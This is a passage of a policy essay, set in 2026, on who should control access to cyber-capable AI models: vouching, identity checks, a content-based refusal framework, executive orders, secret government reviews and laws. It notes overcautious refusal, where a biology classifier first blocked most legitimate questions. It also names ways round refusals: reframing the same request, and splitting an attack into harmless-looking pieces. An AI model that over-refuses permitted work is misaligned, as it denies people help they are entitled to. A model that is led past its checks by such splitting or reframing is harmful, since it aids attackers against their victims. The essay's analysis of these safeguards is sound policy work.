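Open-source maintainers could also vouch for one another. Anthropic already relies on a group's judgement when it accepts a testing firm's membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams as proof. A foundation that supports open-source projects could confirm that someone has maintained an image library for six years. The AI company would learn more from this than from a passport, and the maintainer might not need to show one.

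Vouching can fail because a patient attacker can earn a community's trust. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and became a maintainer before planting a backdoor that a programmer discovered in 2024. Vouching would therefore work best for Defense Access, with a limit on how many people each group can sponsor and a penalty for groups that sponsor attackers.

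### Checks that reveal less

An AI company mainly needs to know that a customer is a real person, that it hasn't banned them before, and that somebody could identify them after a serious crime. It rarely needs their date of birth or home address. A verification company could confirm the first two facts, give the AI company a code that stays the same whenever that person applies, and disclose the person's name only if a court ordered it to.

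Some mobile driving licences already let holders share selected facts without showing the whole document. Anthropic doesn't accept these licences, but doing so would spare customers from uploading a full scan of their ID.

This would do little for the researcher studying her government's spyware, because the verification company would still know her name. It would also slow down an AI company that needed to warn other companies or the police during an attack. For most customers, though, it would reduce what a thief could steal from the AI company.

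### Judging the request instead of the person

A company could avoid most of these privacy problems by looking only at what the customer asks the model to do. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose rating each request on five scales and ignoring its stated purpose, because anyone can lie about it. They found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction but complied with a request for the same actions introduced differently.

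The table shows how experts rated a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the access logs. The last column is a rough estimate for the ticket seller in the earlier example, which wants to know whether a malformed image could let an attacker break into its website.

| Scale | What it measures | Password search | Ticket seller's test |
|---|---|---|---|
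| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Medium | Medium to high |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Low to moderate | High |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | How often honest users ask for this | Low | Occasional |

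A company then turns the ratings into rules. The paper's strictest example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. More permissive rules use all five scales, so a company can, for example, accept more risk when defenders often need the help.

The framework would probably have helped Hugging Face. It gives searching a network log for signs of an intrusion as an example of a request with significant defensive benefit, and reading a log contributes little to an attack, even if the log is full of exploit code.

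It wouldn't settle the ticket seller's case, because an attacker who asked for the same test would get the same ratings.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge two other limits:

- The framework judges each request alone and doesn't consider the user's history, so an attacker can split a break-in into harmless-looking pieces, as the Chinese espionage group did in 2025.
- Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. A company with millions of users would need software to do the rating.

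One proposal is to combine the framework with tiered access, so that verified customers could make riskier requests than anonymous ones. The company would then need to check identities only when it couldn't decide on a request from the ratings alone.

Anthropic's experience in biology shows that a company can block far fewer legitimate requests without verifying its users. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The cut was this large partly because the first version blocked so much. People with questions about symptoms or lab results benefited most, while the new classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular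 design. Anthropic has since introduced a separate verification programme for researchers in those fields.

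## Who should set the access rules: companies or governments?

Companies write most of the access rules for coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what evidence they accept, whom they reject and whether anyone may appeal. Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets some new models, but it has not published rules for how it chooses. AI companies could instead agree on common standards and share lists of banned customers, or a law could require every provider to check its customers.

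| | Who pays for mistakes | Who hears an appeal | What stops a move to a laxer provider | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides | Rejected customers and victims of attacks | The company, if it allows appeals | Nothing | Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes |
| The industry shares standards and ban lists | The same people, but one company's mistake follows a customer everywhere | Whoever made the entry, unless members set up a panel | Membership, among members only | Some sharing of information about threats |
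| A law requires checks | Companies through fines, customers through overcautious rejections | A regulator or court, if the law provides for it | The law, within one country | Partial rules in China |
| The state approves customers | Rejected customers, and companies that lose sales | Courts, with difficulty if the reasons are secret | Nothing, outside the models on the state's list | Short-lived lists for two models, and a joint review for Anthropic's top tier |

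### When each company decides

A company that sets its own rules can change them within days, which helps when a new model turns out to be better at hacking than anyone expected. But other people suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. If it approves an attacker, most of the damage falls on the victim of the break-in. An honest tester it rejects loses a contract, while the company loses a subscription. The company also has more reason to avoid approving attackers than to avoid rejecting honest testers, because an attack by an approved customer would make headlines and a wrongful rejection rarely does.

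Rejected applicants can appeal only to the company, if it allows appeals. They can also apply to a competitor, which protects honest applicants from one company's errors but gives attackers another chance.

### Shared standards and ban lists

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but objects that outsiders can't tell who sets the tiers, what criteria they use, or what recourse rejected people have. RUSI wants the industry to develop common benchmarks and processes, partly to protect the companies themselves, since a company that negotiates alone with a government has little leverage and a common standard would make it easier to resist pressure.

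A standard could, for example, make a CVE credit count as proof of skill, or require every provider to answer an appeal within ten days. The five-person testing firm in the earlier example could then prepare one application instead of several.

The industry has taken only early steps toward a common list of banned customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

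For years, payment companies have shared a list of shops that banks have dropped. When a bank stops processing card payments for a shop because of fraud, it generally has to add the shop to Mastercard's MATCH list, which other banks check before they accept a new shop. An entry normally lasts five years, and Mastercard usually leaves corrections to the bank that added it.

A shared list of rejected applicants spreads both correct and mistaken rejections to every company that uses it. Suppose three AI companies each reject 80% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent. If they decide separately, an attacker who applies to all three has a 49% chance of being accepted by at least one, while an honest applicant has a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the first rejection goes on a list that all three obey, the attacker's chance falls to 20%, but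 the honest applicant's chance of losing access everywhere rises to 10%, which is 1,000 people in every 10,000 instead of 10.

The real difference would be smaller, because the companies' mistakes already overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, so someone whose passport Persona's software wrongly rejects may fail verification at both. The companies could also avoid most of the harm by listing only customers they have caught misusing a model, not those who failed to convince a reviewer. Even then, a customer whose API key was stolen could end up on the list, and would need a way to appeal to someone other than the company that listed them.

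### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then do three things:

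- ask the government whether a model qualifies;
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to select "trusted partners" who get the model early.

All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access. It has no criteria for choosing them and no rules for verifying customers. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an organisation left off the list would need another legal basis to sue.

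A developer that stays out faces no penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the developer may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trying to become a trusted partner itself.

### The approved customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

The framework did not exist yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this approach was "not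 our preferred long term model" for releases.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with around 20 organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that the company didn't name them or say what kinds of organisations they were.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved each name individually. OpenAI wrote only that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told the government which partners were participating. After more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

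The official seems to be right legally, since OpenAI could have refused. But two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid the same treatment. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* similarly argues that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request over Mythos, but would have risked worsening an already poor relationship.

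The harm to customers was small in this case, because those outside the group of 20 waited 13 days and could use OpenAI's older models in the meantime. But they had no published criteria to meet and no official to appeal to, and the same would have been true if the restriction had lasted longer.

### The secret review of August

The administration finished the framework on 1 August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. Axios couldn't establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

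*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Developers submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several parts of the government review it for up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's employees have limited access to it. These restrictions could prevent some accidents, since an unreleased model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

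Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director wouldn't name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

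More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

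A detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, so there is good reason to keep some of the testing framework secret. But in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government could withhold just those details and publish its definitions and criteria. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, fears that companies might otherwise win approval through political connections. He also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage after the government had approved its model. If approval protects the company from liability, the victims of an attack will bear the losses caused by both the company's false claim and the officials' mistake in approving the model.

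### Do any laws require customer checks?

American laws and bills on advanced AI mostly regulate models and their developers, and leave it to the developers to decide whom to serve.

- **Bills in Congress.** The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The main provisions they describe don't include a duty to verify customers, though a regulator with that much power could presumably demand checks as a condition of release.
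- **State laws.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these duties involves verifying customers. But if a company wrote customer checks into its published framework, California could hold it to them.
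- **The European Union.** The AI Act doesn't require AI companies to verify their customers. It lets the EU's AI Office demand information and evaluate models, on a legal basis that anyone can read, which RUSI contrasts with the classified American threshold. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act mentions limiting access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure.
- **The United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute tests models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, as Levi and colleagues note, and the tests concern the models rather than their users.
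- **China.** The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer AI-generated content to confirm users' real identities, for example through a telephone or ID number. The provisions are mainly about published content and don't require a review of what the customer wants the service for.

A law that required checks would penalize companies for some of their mistakes, which could make them too cautious. Banks risk large fines if they serve a money launderer and usually none if they turn away a charity, so many have closed the accounts of charities that work in war zones. An AI company in the same position would probably reject an independent researcher with an unusual CV. To prevent this, the law could also require companies to give written reasons for a rejection and allow an appeal to somebody outside the company.

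Companies also try to shape such laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### For and against state approval

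Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on AI policy at OpenAI, opposes classified tests run by the intelligence community. He warned of "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). He had earlier described the White House's handling of Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

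Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers recover the cost of a model mainly in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts five months, a 13-day delay takes up about 9% of it and a 30-day delay takes up 20%. Ball adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies. His employer has a lot of money at stake, but the argument is sound as long as competitors don't face the same delay, which is the case for Chinese developers.

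Some critics of the White House still want the government involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, was glad that the White House had begun to act, but called opaque, politicised decisions about access "maximally Not The Way". Transformer argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what happens to abilities that matter for national security, and that the decision should be based on a law with concrete thresholds.

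The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations. They point out that companies' voluntary promises cover only what the companies choose to include. The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Formalising it would still help anyone who wants to challenge a decision, because Congress could require published criteria and give applicants a right to appeal.

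Approving a model's customers would also be harder for a government than licensing the model. Officials can check a few dozen models a year against a written standard, but they would have to judge the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic expects to need advanced security abilities. They would have the same reason as companies to be too strict, because they will be blamed if they approve an attacker, while hardly anyone will notice if they refuse an honest firm.

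### Fixed tiers by capability

Another proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), would sort AI systems into three permanent tiers with different rules for users. Anyone could anonymously use systems meant for learning. Users of more capable systems for research and development would have to register and, towards the top of that tier, prove their identity. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and nobody could publish those systems' weights.

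Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent body rate AI systems, because nobody checks developers who rate their own systems, and laws are slow and use crude thresholds. The body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful system into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

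The autonomy rating is a problem for coding agents. It runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start other agents. A system that works for long periods with authority to act on its own gets a 3, which pushes it towards the top tier even if its other ratings are lower. Many ordinary coding agents fit that description, so a programmer who leaves one fixing bugs overnight might need the same vetting as a professional who tests power grids by attacking them.

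The rating also depends on the harness. A model might belong in the middle tier when it answers questions in a chat window, but in the top tier when a harness lets it run all night. The company that hosts the model often doesn't control which harness its customers use.

Toh and Jain want international rules to come from a body like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Companies follow those standards because their equipment otherwise can't communicate with everyone else's. A developer that ignored the access tiers would have no such problem, and might even gain the customers its competitors had turned away.

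### Providers without checks

If each company sets its own rules, an attacker who fails Anthropic's check could still rent access to GLM-5.3 from any small American company that offers it and asks only for a payment card.

A shared ban list would help only if the small company joined. Shops can't easily avoid Mastercard's list, because they need a bank to accept card payments. An AI host can download GLM-5.3 without anyone's approval, but it still needs chips to run the model. If it rents them from Amazon or Google, those companies could require it to check its own customers.

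A law could cover a small company directly if it applied to everyone who offers a dangerous ability. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it may not cover a smaller company that hosts somebody else's model. A law on AI hosts could include small firms, as the 2024 proposal for cloud customers would have done.

The forms of state approval that the US government has tried would not affect the small company. The list for GPT-5.6 Sol covered only OpenAI's customers, and the August framework seems to leave out open-weight models. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

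No American access rules, whether set by companies or the government, can make a foreign company check its customers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a week after the public launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't need the US government's permission. The government could pressure banks and cloud companies to stop serving a foreign company that hosts a model, but it couldn't do anything about a copy of the model on an attacker's own server.

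Strict American rules may also push honest customers toward foreign models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries which fear losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones. RUSI gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore made that choice in 2025, before the American restrictions, but the restrictions give other countries another reason to do the same.
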